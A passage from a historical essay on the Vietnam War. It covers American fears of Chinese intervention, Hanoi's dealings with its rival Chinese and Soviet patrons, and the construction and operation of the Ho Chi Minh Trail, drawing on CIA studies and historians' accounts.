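The United States sent troops to South Vietnam despite Chinese warnings. In 1965 its force there grew from 23,000 advisers to 184,000 troops, according to The National Interest's *America's Last 'Pivot' to Asia* (2015). Chinese Premier Zhou Enlai had told Pakistani President Ayub Khan that the Americans planned to send three divisions at most. The limits Johnson accepted applied mainly to North Vietnam.

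President Johnson never authorised an invasion of North Vietnam. Notes of a White House meeting on 22 July 1965 show him asking whether hundreds of thousands of American troops would bring in China and the Soviet Union. General Harold Johnson, the army's chief of staff, did not think so. The president answered that Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in Korea, had not expected China to enter that war either. In April 1967 General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, wanted up to 200,000 more men. The president asked him at what point the enemy would call for volunteers, and Westmoreland replied only that it was a good question.

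American aircraft needed special permission to attack anything within 30 nautical miles of the Chinese border in the west or 25 in the east. A jet flying at 480 knots covers 30 nautical miles in under four minutes, so the zone also guarded against navigation errors. American aircraft did attack the Dong Dang line, and in August 1967 Johnson approved some railway targets inside the zone, so Walton overstates the restrictions when he writes that Johnson's government refused to bomb the rail links with China. On 21 August 1967 two navy bombers strayed into China and Chinese forces shot both down, but neither government treated this as a reason for war.

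**Hanoi and Haiphong.** Pilots also needed Washington's approval for targets within 30 nautical miles of Hanoi or 10 of Haiphong. Tighter limits applied within 10 nautical miles of Hanoi and 4 of Haiphong. Johnson relaxed these rules for particular targets, including the fuel depots bombed in 1966. He had the rules partly because he feared China, but also because he wanted to limit civilian deaths and keep negotiations possible.

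At Haiphong, the more immediate worry was the Soviet Union, whose ships used the port. National Security Action Memorandum 328, which recorded Johnson's decisions of April 1965, postponed mining the ports pending further study and warned of "major political complications", especially with the Soviet Union. Later that year, *SNIE 10 12 65*, an estimate by American intelligence agencies, assessed the likely reaction to a wider air campaign that included mining the main ports after giving ships enough warning to leave. Johnson did not adopt the mining proposal. In June 1967, American aircraft strafed a Soviet freighter, the *Turkestan*, at the port of Cam Pha and killed a crewman. Moscow protested, but Kosygin still met Johnson in New Jersey three weeks later.

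These limits helped North Vietnam most by slowing the escalation of the bombing. Zhai agrees with the political scientist John Garver that Beijing contributed substantially to Hanoi's victory by encouraging Washington to escalate gradually, which gave the North Vietnamese time to adapt. Washington also escalated gradually because some of Johnson's advisers believed that the threat of worse bombing would persuade Hanoi to give in.

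Giap later said that Beijing had in effect told the Americans they could bomb Vietnam at will as long as they left China alone, and that his side felt it "had been stabbed in the back". Zhou's message could be read that way, and the June agreement required Hanoi to do its own fighting while the war stayed at its existing level. But Rolling Thunder had begun a month before Zhou spoke to Ayub, so the message cannot have persuaded Johnson to start bombing.

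### Would China have fought?

Walton thinks Johnson and McNamara greatly overestimated the danger of war with China. In 1950 the American advance in Korea threatened Manchuria, where much of China's heavy industry lay within 200 kilometres of the border, and the communist government had been in power for only about a year. China had nothing as valuable near Vietnam. By the mid-1960s it had also quarrelled with the Soviet Union and was recovering from a famine that had killed tens of millions of people. Its army was full of conscripts who had never fought, and in June 1965 the army abolished ranks.

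A Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum of 2 March 1964 supports part of this case. The chiefs thought China was unlikely to send large ground units to Indochina except in a campaign against all of Southeast Asia. They calculated that the communist supply system could support thirteen Chinese and nine North Vietnamese infantry divisions in the dry season, and that China might add about 400 jet fighters and 125 light bombers. Walton concludes that such a force could not have beaten the Americans, who would have controlled the air and could have bombed the few roads south.

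China's weakness would not have made a war with it easy. The United States had far better weapons in Korea too, yet it fought for almost three years after China intervened before it got an armistice. Walton cites a poll from March 1966 in which 73 percent of Americans wanted to fight on even if China sent large numbers of troops. That is weak evidence of how they would have felt after two years of such a war, and Walton himself notes how unpopular the Korean War became. The chiefs also wrote their memorandum before Mao's promises to Dung and well before the agreement of June 1965.

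China's preparations at home suggest that it took the risk of war seriously. After the Gulf of Tonkin incident, it moved four air divisions and an anti-aircraft division close to the Vietnamese border. It also began the "Third Front", a very expensive programme to build industry deep inland, where it could survive an American attack on the coast. Walton takes this as evidence of a defensive outlook, but Chinese leaders who feared an invasion of China also had a strong reason to fight an American army in northern Vietnam before it reached the border.

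The North Vietnamese were not certain that China would rescue them. A second HistoryNet article reports that Giap told his subordinates to avoid provoking the Americans into a ground war in the North, "no matter how limited". In its view, Giap expected to fight alone. The June agreement gave him reason to expect help, but China's refusal to send pilots a few weeks later made that help less certain.

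Villard concludes that American fears were "not irrational" and that China would probably have intervened if American troops had approached Hanoi. Walton also accepts that China would probably have tried to fight if the United States had occupied the Red River Delta in 1965, though his general argument suggests more disagreement with Villard. China's response to a landing just north of the demilitarised zone is harder to judge, because Villard thinks China would only have sent more aid, and Walton also thinks it might have stayed out.

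The risk fell after 1966, when the Cultural Revolution turned China's leaders, officials and soldiers against one another. In June 1966, NZPA-Reuter's *China Avoiding Direct War* reported that the US government's leading China experts already thought the purges in Beijing made direct Chinese involvement less likely. Johnson could therefore have taken somewhat greater risks in 1967 than in 1965. But an invasion might have united China's quarrelling factions, and he could not safely test whether it would.

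### The mining of Haiphong in 1972

In May 1972 Nixon mined North Vietnam's ports, a step Johnson had put off. Nixon had visited Beijing in February, and PAVN had begun its conventional offensive in the South at the end of March. American bombers returned to the Haiphong area in April and damaged several Soviet ships there. On 8 May Nixon announced that American aircraft were mining the ports. He gave foreign ships three periods of daylight to leave before the mines became active, much as the planners had assumed in 1965.

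Neither China nor the Soviet Union entered the war. China sent fuel and minesweepers, and Shao and Zhang identify 1972 as a peak year for Chinese aid. The Soviet Union protested, but its leaders received Nixon for a summit on 22 May, two weeks after his announcement.

China's restraint when Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbors in 1972 does not by itself show that it would have been as restrained in 1965. By 1972, China and the Soviet Union both had something to lose in their relations with Washington. Nixon also had fewer than 70,000 troops left in South Vietnam and was withdrawing them, so nobody could mistake the mining for the first stage of an invasion.

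The June 1965 agreement is better evidence on that point. Under it, China would send combat forces only if South Vietnamese or American troops attacked the North, and Zhou's message threatened war only if the Americans attacked China. Mining Haiphong would have met neither condition, so China would probably have tolerated it under Johnson too, unless it looked like preparation for a landing. The Soviet response is harder to predict because many of the ships at risk were Soviet, but Moscow's reaction to the attack on the *Turkestan* suggests it would have been cautious.

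Even so, Johnson probably did not lose much by leaving the port open. The Defense Department estimated in 1967 that North Vietnam could still import more than it was using even if the United States combined mining with unrestricted bombing, and in 1972 supplies did shift to the land routes from China. Walton believes that fear of China "contributed mightily" to the American defeat, but that claim depends mostly on what an invasion of North Vietnam could have achieved. Nixon did not invade either, and an invasion was the step most likely to bring China into the war.

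## How Hanoi drew aid from two rival patrons

China and the Soviet Union both armed North Vietnam against the Americans while treating each other as enemies. Each feared losing Vietnam to the other, and Hanoi used that fear to get more aid from both. Their quarrel also delayed Soviet cargo and helped cause a war between Vietnam and China less than four years after Saigon fell.

### The Sino-Soviet split

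The Sino-Soviet split was the breakdown of the alliance that China and the Soviet Union had formed in 1950. It began in February 1956, when Khrushchev condemned his predecessor Stalin in a secret speech that the Chinese party considered a serious error. In 1959 Moscow ended an agreement to share nuclear technology with China. Mao accused Khrushchev of betraying Marxism by seeking "peaceful coexistence" with the United States, and between September 1963 and July 1964 China published nine polemics against Soviet policy. Each government claimed to lead the world's communist movement. Radchenko, in *The Vietnam War and the Sino-Soviet Split* (2025), argues that they helped Vietnam largely to prove that claim.

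Hanoi tried not to choose between the Soviet Union and China. According to the Wilson Center's *Vietnam and the Sino-Soviet Split, 1960-1965*, Hanoi thought its revolution needed both countries, and China tolerated this for years although it badly wanted Hanoi's support against Moscow. In 1961 Ho Chi Minh pleaded with Khrushchev to forgive Albania, which had fallen out with Moscow. Mao concluded that Ho feared Vietnam would be expelled next.

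While Khrushchev ruled, the rivalry brought Hanoi little Soviet aid. He expected client governments to stand with him against China, and he left most North Vietnamese requests unanswered. When the Vietnamese party decided in December 1963 to widen the war in the South, China was willing to supply the weapons and Khrushchev was not, so Hanoi moved closer to Beijing.

After overthrowing Nikita Khrushchev in October 1964, Leonid Brezhnev, the new party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the new premier, sharply increased aid to Hanoi and stopped pressing it to take sides. They wanted recognition as rightful heads of the communist world, and Vietnam was the obvious place to earn it. They also proposed joint action with China, but Beijing kept refusing. *Breaking the Ring of Encirclement* (Khoo, 2010) calls this policy "aid as a wedge" because each refusal made China look like the obstacle to Vietnam's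 war effort.

### The bidding of 1965

In mid-1965 Le Thanh Nghi, a North Vietnamese deputy premier, toured the communist capitals asking for help. In Moscow, Brezhnev told him it was sad that the Chinese were obstructing Soviet supplies for selfish reasons. In Beijing, Zhou Enlai told him that the Soviet Union had given more to Egypt, India and Indonesia than it was giving Vietnam.

In July Moscow signed a new aid agreement with Hanoi. The next day China granted Hanoi one billion yuan in economic and technical aid, effective immediately. It added $20 million and 85 million roubles from its scarce foreign currency so that Hanoi could buy abroad what China could not make. The two aid agreements that Shao and Zhang list for 1964 were worth only $1 million and 10 million roubles.

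The timing suggests that Beijing was watching Moscow, but a billion-yuan grant takes more than a day to negotiate. American bombing had been going on since March, and China would have increased its aid that year even without Soviet competition. The rivalry probably made the grant larger and led China to sign it sooner.

It is harder to say which patron gave more. Khoo, citing the historian Ilya Gaiduk, puts communist aid to Hanoi at about $1.5 billion from 1965 to the beginning of 1967, with 44.8 percent from China and 36.8 percent from the Soviet Union. China's share would be about $670 million, far above the CIA's estimate of $390 million for a slightly longer period. On either count, the Soviet Union was the larger donor by the end of 1967. Its lead was even greater in military aid, because Hanoi increasingly wanted heavy and advanced weapons that China could not supply.

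### Beijing refuses joint action

Kosygin stopped in Beijing on his way to and from Hanoi in February 1965, when Sino-Soviet relations were strained. At a Kremlin reception the previous November, the Soviet defence minister had told a Chinese marshal that China should get rid of Mao as Moscow had got rid of Khrushchev. Zhou nevertheless seemed enthusiastic when Kosygin spoke of sending artillery, tanks and missiles to Hanoi. He urged Kosygin to send them faster and promised to help move them by rail.

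Mao then met Kosygin and told him that the struggle between their parties would last ten thousand years. Mao asked whether Moscow would treat an attack on China as an attack on the Soviet Union, and Kosygin did not reply. The only practical result of the visit was an understanding that Soviet supplies could cross China.

In April Moscow proposed a meeting of the three governments to coordinate aid. Le Duan and Giap endorsed the idea, but Beijing rejected it. That spring Soviet leaders also asked to send 4,000 military personnel through China, to fly from Chinese airfields in defence of North Vietnam, and to open an air corridor. In a letter that Mao approved in July, the Chinese refused and accused Moscow of trying to control China. Mao may have believed the accusation. Soviet aircraft based in southern China would have been a serious matter for a government that expected no help from Moscow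 if the Americans attacked.

### Soviet cargo on Chinese railways

North Vietnam expected Soviet arms to arrive by rail almost at once. On 13 February 1965 it asked the international commission that supervised the Geneva accords to withdraw its inspection teams, two of which sat at the railheads on the Chinese border. According to the CIA's longer version of *The Sino-Soviet Dispute on Aid to North Vietnam (1965-1968)*, Moscow asked on 25 February to fly the first shipment across China, and Beijing refused three days later. The two governments then spent all of March arguing about rail transport while no Soviet arms moved.

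They signed a two-year agreement on 30 March. The CIA's *The Sino-Soviet Dispute on Aid to North Vietnam (1965-1968)* (1968), a summary of the same research, pieces together its terms from later Soviet and Chinese statements:

1. China carried military goods free of charge, but only the types of weapon named in the agreement and only up to a fixed tonnage in each month, quarter and year.
2. Moscow had to submit a transport plan at least 30 days before each shipment reached China.
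3. Any new type of weapon needed a supplementary agreement, which China would not sign until Hanoi had confirmed that it wanted the weapon.
4. Chinese inspectors could examine everything. By some accounts they opened every crate and dismantled every weapon, which took days for each train.

These rules gave Beijing a month's warning of what Moscow was sending and a chance to talk Hanoi out of accepting it. Chinese officials sent the Vietnamese "appraisals" of the quality of Soviet equipment. Moscow seems to have held back some advanced weapons because Chinese engineers might copy them.

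| Period | What China delayed or blocked | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 1965 | A flight of 30 transport aircraft with anti-aircraft guns and ammunition | Fear of spying and of provoking the Americans |
| March 1965 | All Soviet military aid, for a month | Dispute over inspection and terms |
| March–July 1965 | The first SA-2 missiles, which could have been in use earlier | Chinese objections to Soviet crews, at least in part |
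| Autumn 1965 | Forty anti-aircraft guns and ten mobile workshops, until about the end of the year | China said the agreement did not cover them |
| January–February 1967 | Military trains | Deliberate pressure, perhaps over peace talks |
| May 1967 | Six aircraft, apparently carrying crated MiGs | China refused permission at the last minute |
| July–September 1967 | Military trains; missile trains for a month in September | Red Guards, the radical youth groups of the Cultural Revolution, were looting weapons |
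| May–July 1968 | Military trains, including missile trains in June | Factional fighting along the railway |

Military trains thus ran into serious trouble in about nine of the 42 months from March 1965 to August 1968. Most of the cargo did arrive, though late. To estimate how fast missiles and crated aircraft were arriving, the CIA had to rely on occasional observations of their later use in North Vietnam and incomplete photographs of the country's stocks.

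In a November 1967 document, the Soviet party complained that the renewed agreement allowed only 9,000 to 10,000 tons of military freight a month through China, when Hanoi needed more than 30,000. Moscow had good reason to exaggerate the shortfall, and the CIA thought the limit might reflect what the damaged railways could carry. Even 10,000 tons a month is about 330 tons a day, nearly ten times what communist forces in South Vietnam had to bring in from outside in 1967.

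The CIA concluded that the dispute had no significant effect on the war in the South, since the disputed cargo was mostly equipment for defending the North. It thought air and coastal defences had probably suffered for short periods. The worst delay was probably the first, when Hanoi hesitated through the spring of 1965 over whether to accept Soviet missile crews or wait until its own men finished training in the autumn. During those months, American pilots could bomb from heights that the missiles later made dangerous.

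Beijing pointed out that Moscow could have avoided the railways by sending weapons in its own ships. Soviet officials told foreign communists that this risked a clash with the American navy, and accused the Chinese of wanting to watch two tigers fight from a safe hill. Radchenko writes that Moscow did begin to send arms by sea. However, a 1968 CIA review of intelligence and political sources found that Soviet ships were not carrying them, at least not large or advanced weapons. The CIA's evidence is more detailed for the years up to 1968. Some Soviet economic cargo moved from rail to sea early in 1966, which may explain part of the disagreement.

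Hanoi had some leverage in these disputes. From the autumn of 1966 its own officials took charge of Soviet military cargo at the Sino-Soviet border, so anyone who interfered with the cargo after that was clearly interfering with Vietnamese property. In July 1968 North Vietnamese diplomats began complaining to foreigners about the blocked trains. Mao personally endorsed an order on 3 July to clear the line, and two days later three priority trains went south under military escort.

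### Did aid buy obedience?

Each patron wanted Hanoi to change its policy. In October 1965 Zhou warned Pham Van Dong against Moscow's help: "It will be better without the Soviet aid." Dong travelled on to Moscow and asked for more aid. When Brezhnev raised the possibility of peace talks, Dong's interpreter read out a prepared refusal. "An old story," Brezhnev wrote in his diary. Soviet leaders kept hinting at talks but did not push hard, because they feared driving Hanoi back to Beijing.

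China opposed negotiations until 1970, but for most of the 1960s its advice is poor evidence of its influence over Hanoi, because Le Duan also wanted to fight until he had won a decisive victory. A better test of that influence came on 3 April 1968, when Hanoi announced without consulting Beijing that it was ready to talk to the Americans. Ten days later Zhou Enlai told Pham Van Dong that the Vietnamese compromised too easily. In June Mao authorised demonstrations outside North Vietnam's consulates in three Chinese cities.

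Beijing promised aid as well as complaining. By September 1968 it had agreed to a package of 770 million yuan, but Hanoi could spend only 50 million of that immediately. Shao and Zhang suggest that Beijing held back the rest as a reward for better behaviour, though they also note that China's economy was too weak to pay it. Hanoi kept negotiating in Paris, even after China cut its arms deliveries steeply in 1969 and 1970 and brought its troops home. Mao eventually accepted Hanoi's policy, telling Le Duan in May 1970 that he was free to negotiate and praising Hanoi's diplomacy that September.

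Shao and Zhang conclude that there is no evidence that Chinese aid influenced Hanoi's decisions or its conduct of the war. The record from 1965 to 1975 mostly supports them on the large questions of whether to fight, when to attack and when to talk. The main exception may be January 1967. Le Duan had apparently just told Mao that Hanoi would accept talks under the right conditions, and North Vietnam's foreign minister had publicly hinted at this. Within three weeks, Chinese crowds were besieging the Soviet embassy in Beijing and Soviet trains were running late. The pressure eased in the second week of February, just as Hanoi told the Chinese that it would reject a new offer from Johnson.

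The CIA offered this link only as a conjecture. China was staging diplomatic incidents in several capitals that winter, and Hanoi had its own reasons for refusing Johnson. But the North Vietnamese were worried about China. In July 1967 Nguyen Van Vinh, a senior party official, said that "we do not fear the Americans but fear the Chinese comrades".

Patrons had more control over what Hanoi fought with. Moscow apparently promised it Komar boats, small fast craft armed with guided missiles, in late 1964, but later refused to deliver them to Vietnamese ports. Soviet leaders seem to have feared that Hanoi would use them against American warships. They also declined to supply coastal defence missiles. Chinese objections helped keep the first SA-2s out of action for months in 1965. Shao and Zhang's conclusion is therefore too broad if it covers the conduct of the war as well as the decisions behind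 it.

During the French war, Chinese objections led the Vietnamese Politburo to drop a campaign plan within weeks in 1953, and China and the Soviet Union together pressed the Vietnamese to accept less at Geneva in 1954. At the time, the Viet Minh had one main supplier, China, and Moscow supported its policy. After 1965, a threat from either patron gave the other a chance to gain influence in Hanoi.

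### Détente and larger pledges

The split eventually gave China a reason to approach the United States. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet border troops fought on an island in the Ussuri River, and Mao began to fear attack from both superpowers at once. That month he told his foreign minister that China was isolated and that it would be better to ease tensions. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, visited Beijing, and the two governments announced that Nixon would also visit.

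The Chinese had not consulted Hanoi before inviting Nixon. Le Duc Tho, Hanoi's chief negotiator in Paris, called the invitation "completely unexpected". In November Dong went to Beijing and asked the Chinese to cancel the visit, without success. Giap told the Soviet leaders a few days later that China's general strategy was now compromise with the Americans. When Kosygin asked at whose expense, Giap replied that both of them could guess. Le Duan later said that China had thrown a lifebuoy to a drowning Nixon. Hanoi saw Nixon's summit with Brezhnev in May 1972 as a second betrayal.

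China tried to make up for the damage with money. The table gives the main pledges from Shao and Zhang.

| Date | Chinese pledge to Hanoi | Events around it |
|---|---|---|
| October 1970 | 1.2 billion yuan and $60 million for 1971 | American troops had entered Cambodia that spring; Mao had just accepted the Paris talks |
| February 1971 | A further 400 million yuan | South Vietnamese troops had entered Laos a week earlier |
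| September 1971 | 1.8 billion yuan and $80 million for 1972 | Kissinger had visited Beijing in July |
| June 1972 | A further 207 million yuan and $20 million | The United States had mined the northern ports in May |
| November 1972 | 1.35 billion yuan and $100 million for 1973 | Hanoi and Washington had reached a basic agreement in October |
| For 1974 | 2.5 billion yuan | Hanoi had asked for 8.1 billion |
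| October 1974 | 850 million yuan and $50 million for 1975 | Zhou had said in August that it was time to stop |
| September 1975 | A loan of 100 million yuan for 1976 | Saigon had fallen in April |

The increase in Chinese aid began nine months before Kissinger's visit, so guilt over détente cannot explain all of it. American and South Vietnamese operations in Cambodia and Laos also gave China reasons to help. But the pledge of September 1971 was the largest up to then, and Shao and Zhang treat it as a token of good faith to a suspicious ally.

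Shao and Zhang also give yearly aid totals of 1.746 billion yuan for 1971, 2.231 billion for 1972 and 1.552 billion for 1973. These equal the dollar pledges in the table at exchange rates of between 2 and 2.5 yuan per dollar, so they measure what China promised for each year and may differ from what arrived. China did deliver record quantities of heavy weapons in those three years.

More aid did not make Hanoi more obedient. Its leaders responded to the two summits by seeking as much aid as they could from both patrons while relying on their own strategy. Their offensive of March 1972 aimed to force a settlement on Hanoi's terms, and PAVN lost about 100,000 men in it. Chinese leaders then advised Hanoi to be flexible about the future of South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, whose removal it was demanding. The Paris agreement of January 1973 left Thieu in office, but the failed offensive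 and the American bombing explain that concession at least as well as Chinese advice does.

### From the last grants to the war of 1979

After the Paris agreement, China and North Vietnam wanted different things. China hoped for five to ten years of calm in Indochina, with South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia independent and neutral. Hanoi promised not to hurry unification, but asked for 8.1 billion yuan for 1974, more than five times the total for 1973. It received 2.5 billion, which was a record, and China promised another 2 billion to the Provisional Revolutionary Government, which the communists had set up in the South. The Chinese thought Hanoi's request was unrealistic, and the Vietnamese resented the answer.

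In July 1973 China had also begun to deal directly with the southern government, as if it were a separate state. Hanoi protested, and Beijing had to go back to sending its aid for the South through Hanoi. In August 1974, a year after assuring Le Duan that aid would stay the same for five years, Zhou told Le Thanh Nghi that Vietnam had been taking nearly half of all Chinese foreign aid. In August 1975 Beijing turned down a new request, saying that Hanoi had captured plenty of weapons in the South.

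Hanoi turned to Moscow. In 1973 Le Duan had told Brezhnev that he had worried since the mid-1960s about the Chinese troops massed in southern China. Beijing had positioned some of these troops to deter an American invasion of North Vietnam. In 1978 Vietnam signed a treaty of alliance with Moscow, and China ended its remaining aid. Vietnam then invaded Cambodia and overthrew its Chinese-backed government. In February 1979 Chinese troops invaded northern Vietnam.

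Khoo argues that the Sino-Soviet conflict was the main cause of this break. Once Beijing regarded Moscow as its chief enemy, every Vietnamese step towards the Soviet Union became a threat to China. When the Sino-Soviet conflict eased in the mid-1980s, Vietnam cooperated less with Moscow and quarrelled less with China, which fits his argument. Shao and Zhang put more weight on border disputes, Vietnam's treatment of its ethnic Chinese minority and an older distrust of China. These causes are compatible, since a quarrel over borders was more dangerous when China saw a Soviet ally on the other side.

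### When rivalry between patrons helps a client

The years before 1965 suggest that rivalry between patrons is not enough to bring a client aid. A patron must also want the client enough to help it, and accept that the client will keep dealing with the rival. Khrushchev met neither condition and gave Hanoi little, while Brezhnev met both. The client must also stay free to choose between patrons, since a patron has no reason to compete for a client that cannot leave. Hanoi's position was particularly good because China and the Soviet Union were helping it against the same enemy with different goods, so it could use nearly everything that either sent.

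Rivalry between patrons hurts a client when one patron controls the other's supply route, as China did with the railways that carried Soviet aid. It can also lead a patron that fears its rival most to settle with the client's enemy in order to gain help against that rival. China did this in 1971 when it turned to the United States, but by then Hanoi was strong enough to keep fighting, and both patrons were still sending aid.

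Drawing aid from two rival patrons becomes more dangerous when the war ends, because the patrons no longer share an enemy and compete only for the client's loyalty. Distance also mattered, because losing Vietnam as an ally could put a hostile army on China's border but not on the Soviet Union's. Vietnam continued to benefit from the rivalry after 1978, and by 1990 it had received 16.4 billion roubles in Soviet aid, most of which it never repaid. But it now had to defend its northern frontier against China, once its safest rear base.

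## How the Ho Chi Minh Trail was built and run

Chinese and Soviet supplies reached North Vietnam by rail and sea, but most of the fighting on the ground was in the South. From 1959 Group 559 moved men and weapons the rest of the way, at first on foot. By 1975 it had enough trucks and roads to drive most of an army corps towards Saigon.

### Porters with French rifles

In May 1959 the Politburo wanted to arm the southern communists without leaving evidence. Hanoi's allies then favoured peaceful coexistence with the West and would not have welcomed a new war. The Politburo gave the job to Vo Bam, a colonel who knew the central mountains from the French war and now ran the army's farms. *5 đường mòn Hồ Chí Minh* (Đặng, 2020) quotes Vo Bam's memory of the briefing, at which his superior stopped him from taking notes. Vo Bam's target for the year was to send 500 officers and officials south,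 along with 7,000 infantry weapons, enough for 700 platoons. His men were not to leave even a footprint, a cigarette end or a broken branch.

Group 559, named for its founding in May 1959, started with eight men. It soon added a battalion of 447, recruited from a division of southerners who had moved north after the Geneva accords. The men trained to march 20 kilometres through mountains at night with 30 kilograms, or 15 kilometres with 40, and to cook without smoke. They carried old French weapons, because Soviet or Chinese markings would have revealed Hanoi's involvement. Packers greased the guns and wrapped them in three layers of waxed cloth and one of plastic. To test the method, they sank a bundle in a Hanoi river for two weeks and checked that the contents stayed dry.

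The first porters set out on 10 June 1959, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005). Each carried four rifles or a 20-kilogram box of ammunition. They crossed the demilitarised zone and walked past Khe Sanh to the A Shau Valley. In 1960 a plantation owner found a bundle of rifles that porters had left behind. In early 1961 Group 559 began to move the route over the mountains into Laos.

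### Using a neutral country

The Laotian panhandle ran along the northern part of South Vietnam's western border, and the royal government could not control it. The royal army was already fighting the Pathet Lao in the north, and the communists had been strong in the panhandle for years.

In 1962 the United States and North Vietnam signed an agreement in Geneva that made Laos neutral. The Americans withdrew their troops, but Hanoi withdrew only a token number and left about 6,000 in place. Group 559 kept working. In 1966 Pham Van Dong told the journalist Stanley Karnow that North Vietnamese troops in the South were "a myth fabricated by the US imperialists". After the war he told Karnow that Hanoi had sent them down the Trail by the tens of thousands.

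General Westmoreland proposed a ground invasion of Laos to block the Trail. Washington refused, partly because the plan needed three army divisions and partly because Johnson had promised not to widen the war. Despite the Geneva agreement on Laotian neutrality, the United States bombed the panhandle regularly from April 1965 and sent in small patrols. It kept both secret from the American public until March 1970, but it could not have hidden three divisions. The agreement thus mainly restrained what Washington could do openly, while Hanoi kept an army in Laos and denied it. In 1970 Congress banned American ground troops from Laos, so when Washington backed an invasion the following year, it had to rely on South Vietnamese soldiers.

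### From paths to roads

North Vietnamese engineers began building roads for trucks while porters still carried most of the supplies. By December 1962 a truck could drive through the Mu Gia Pass, the northernmost crossing into the Laotian panhandle, and on to Ban Dong, near the South Vietnamese border. The engineers began a much larger building programme in 1964. In 1966 they opened a second crossing at the Ban Karai Pass and extended the road network to Cambodia. In December 1969 they opened a third crossing near the western end of the demilitarised zone, which cut the drive to Tchepone, the main junction in the panhandle, from about 145 kilometres to 48. Trucks using it stayed longer in North Vietnam, which American aircraft had largely stopped bombing the year before.

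The table compares Vietnamese figures with estimates from the CIA's *IM 71-41 Logistic Developments in the Laos Panhandle* (1971), a file of memoranda on the Trail.

| Year | CIA: personnel in the panhandle | CIA: roads in the panhandle | Vietnamese figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 400–500 | no figure | about 500 men |
| 1961 | 2,000–2,500 | no figure | no figure |
| 1963 | 3,500–4,500 | no figure | no figure |
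| 1965 | no figure | 550 km | 24,000 men |
| 1967 | 10,000–13,000 | no figure | 2,959 km of roads |
| 1968 | 20,000–30,000 | 1,930 km | no figure |
| 1970–71 | 40,000–50,000 | 3,060 km | 27 military stations |
| 1974–75 | no figure | no figure | about 100,000 men; 20,000 km of roads |

The CIA probably undercounted, because it added up only the units it had identified. Its figure for 1967 is about half the Vietnamese figure for 1965, and it knew of about 16 of the 27 military stations, the regional commands that ran the Trail. Part of the gap arises because the CIA counted only the Laotian panhandle, while Group 559 also worked in Vietnam and Cambodia. VietNamNet's *Ho Chi Minh Trail 60 years and beyond* gives the Vietnamese total for the Trail's length as 20,000 kilometres, close to the 12,000 miles (about 19,300 kilometres) that the historian John Prados gives for all the roads, cutoffs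 and bypasses together.

Most of these roads were dirt. In June 1966 American military intelligence estimated that trucks could use about 1,000 kilometres of them, but only about 300 kilometres all year round. By 1973 a two-lane road surfaced with crushed limestone and gravel ran from the North Vietnamese passes to South Vietnam's Central Highlands. VietNamNet also reports 3,140 kilometres of hidden roads on which trucks could travel by day.

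### Petrol under the rice fields

As the roads grew longer, trucks burned more of the petrol they were delivering. Đặng writes that over distances of a thousand kilometres or more, a truck used a third of its load. Bombing made deliveries even harder. At one blocked stretch, 200 people carried petrol past the craters in rucksacks lined with plastic, and they moved fewer than twenty drums on their first trip. The petrol blistered their backs, and after three trips all 200 rucksacks had fallen apart. Another unit tried a pipeline of hollow bamboo, which worked over 100 metres but burst when they made it longer.

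Hanoi already had two 100-kilometre sets of Soviet steel pipe in storage. In April 1968 the army formed a unit to lay them, made up of 34 men who had never built a pipeline. Two Soviet specialists came to help, but the government would not let them travel into the heavily bombed southern provinces. The men borrowed buffaloes and ploughs from farm cooperatives. Each night they cut a deep furrow across the rice fields, laid about a kilometre of pipe and replanted the rice on top before dawn. To cross the Lam River they dragged 500 metres of pipe along the bottom, mostly by hand, by the light of American flares.

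The first 42 kilometres of the petrol pipeline opened on 10 August 1968. By March 1969 petrol was flowing 350 kilometres from Vinh, on the North Vietnamese coast, through the Mu Gia Pass and into Laos. The pipeline eventually reached Bu Gia Map, north of Saigon. Đặng puts the length of the whole system at about 5,000 kilometres, while VietNamNet puts it at 1,400. The lower figure may leave out the lines north of the Trail, some of which ran side by side.

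*Symbol of Vietnam*, from the state news agency's VietnamPlus, reports that the Trail carried 5.5 million tonnes of petroleum. Even if all of it went by pipeline between August 1968 and the fall of Saigon, that would average over 2,200 tonnes a day, not far below the 2,700 tons a day of total imports that the CIA thought North Vietnam needed in 1972. Another figure, about 270,000 tonnes, works out at 110 tonnes a day and is much more plausible.

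### One load from the border to the A Shau Valley

A crate of ammunition that reached the Ban Karai Pass in January 1971, bound for the A Shau Valley in South Vietnam, would probably have passed through five military stations. Each station (*binh tram*) had 1,500 to 3,000 people, including drivers, engineers and anti-aircraft gunners, and was responsible for an area with many roads and depots. Station 14 ran the pass, Station 32 the roads north of Tchepone, Station 33 those to the southeast, and Station 34 the next stretch south. Station 42 ran Route 922, which led into the valley.

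The crate left the pass soon after nightfall in a convoy of five to fifteen trucks, spaced 30 to 50 yards apart and moving at 16 to 24 kilometres an hour. Soldiers along the road passed on warnings of air attack, and the trucks could pull into parking places under the trees. At about 3 a.m. the drivers began looking for somewhere to unload and hide. They left the crate in one of many small sheds and normally drove back empty the following night. During a big push they made the round trip in one night. Trucks from the next leg collected the crate and took it further south.

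McLeroy writes in *The Ho Chi Minh Trail*, an essay for a group of American veterans, that a driver usually covered a stretch of 24 to 32 kilometres. Drivers travelled the same stretch so often that they could drive parts of it in the dark.

A reporter from Hanoi's army newspaper travelled with the convoys that winter, and the CIA (1971) translated his articles. He never mentions Laos, and he wrote to inspire his readers, so his heroes are always cheerful, but his account of the staff work is more useful. Each morning officers reported how many bombs had hit each stretch of road, how much earth the repairs needed and what percentage of its quota each station had moved. In one day and night, signallers repaired 286 breaks in the telephone lines. Đặng adds that officials of a state bank worked alongside the road crews and calculated how much labour it should take to fill a crater of a given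 size.

If bombs closed one road, supplies could take another. The Ban Karai area had as many as five roads across the border. The newspaper describes a place where engineers could not reopen the only usable road, so a company carried petrol past the gap on their shoulders and lost several men. After hearing the morning reports, the commander visited the site and had a parallel road built. He ordered a third while trucks were using the second, which American aircraft took weeks to find.

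Ammunition usually went by truck, but some of the fuel and food went by river. Crews sealed it in drums or plastic, floated it downstream and caught it with nets and booms. On 12 January 1971 pilots saw 200 to 300 containers drifting down the Se Bang Hieng River. The method used no petrol but depended on the nets. An air strike hit a transfer point on another river the next day, and repairs took two days.

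### Why the short legs helped

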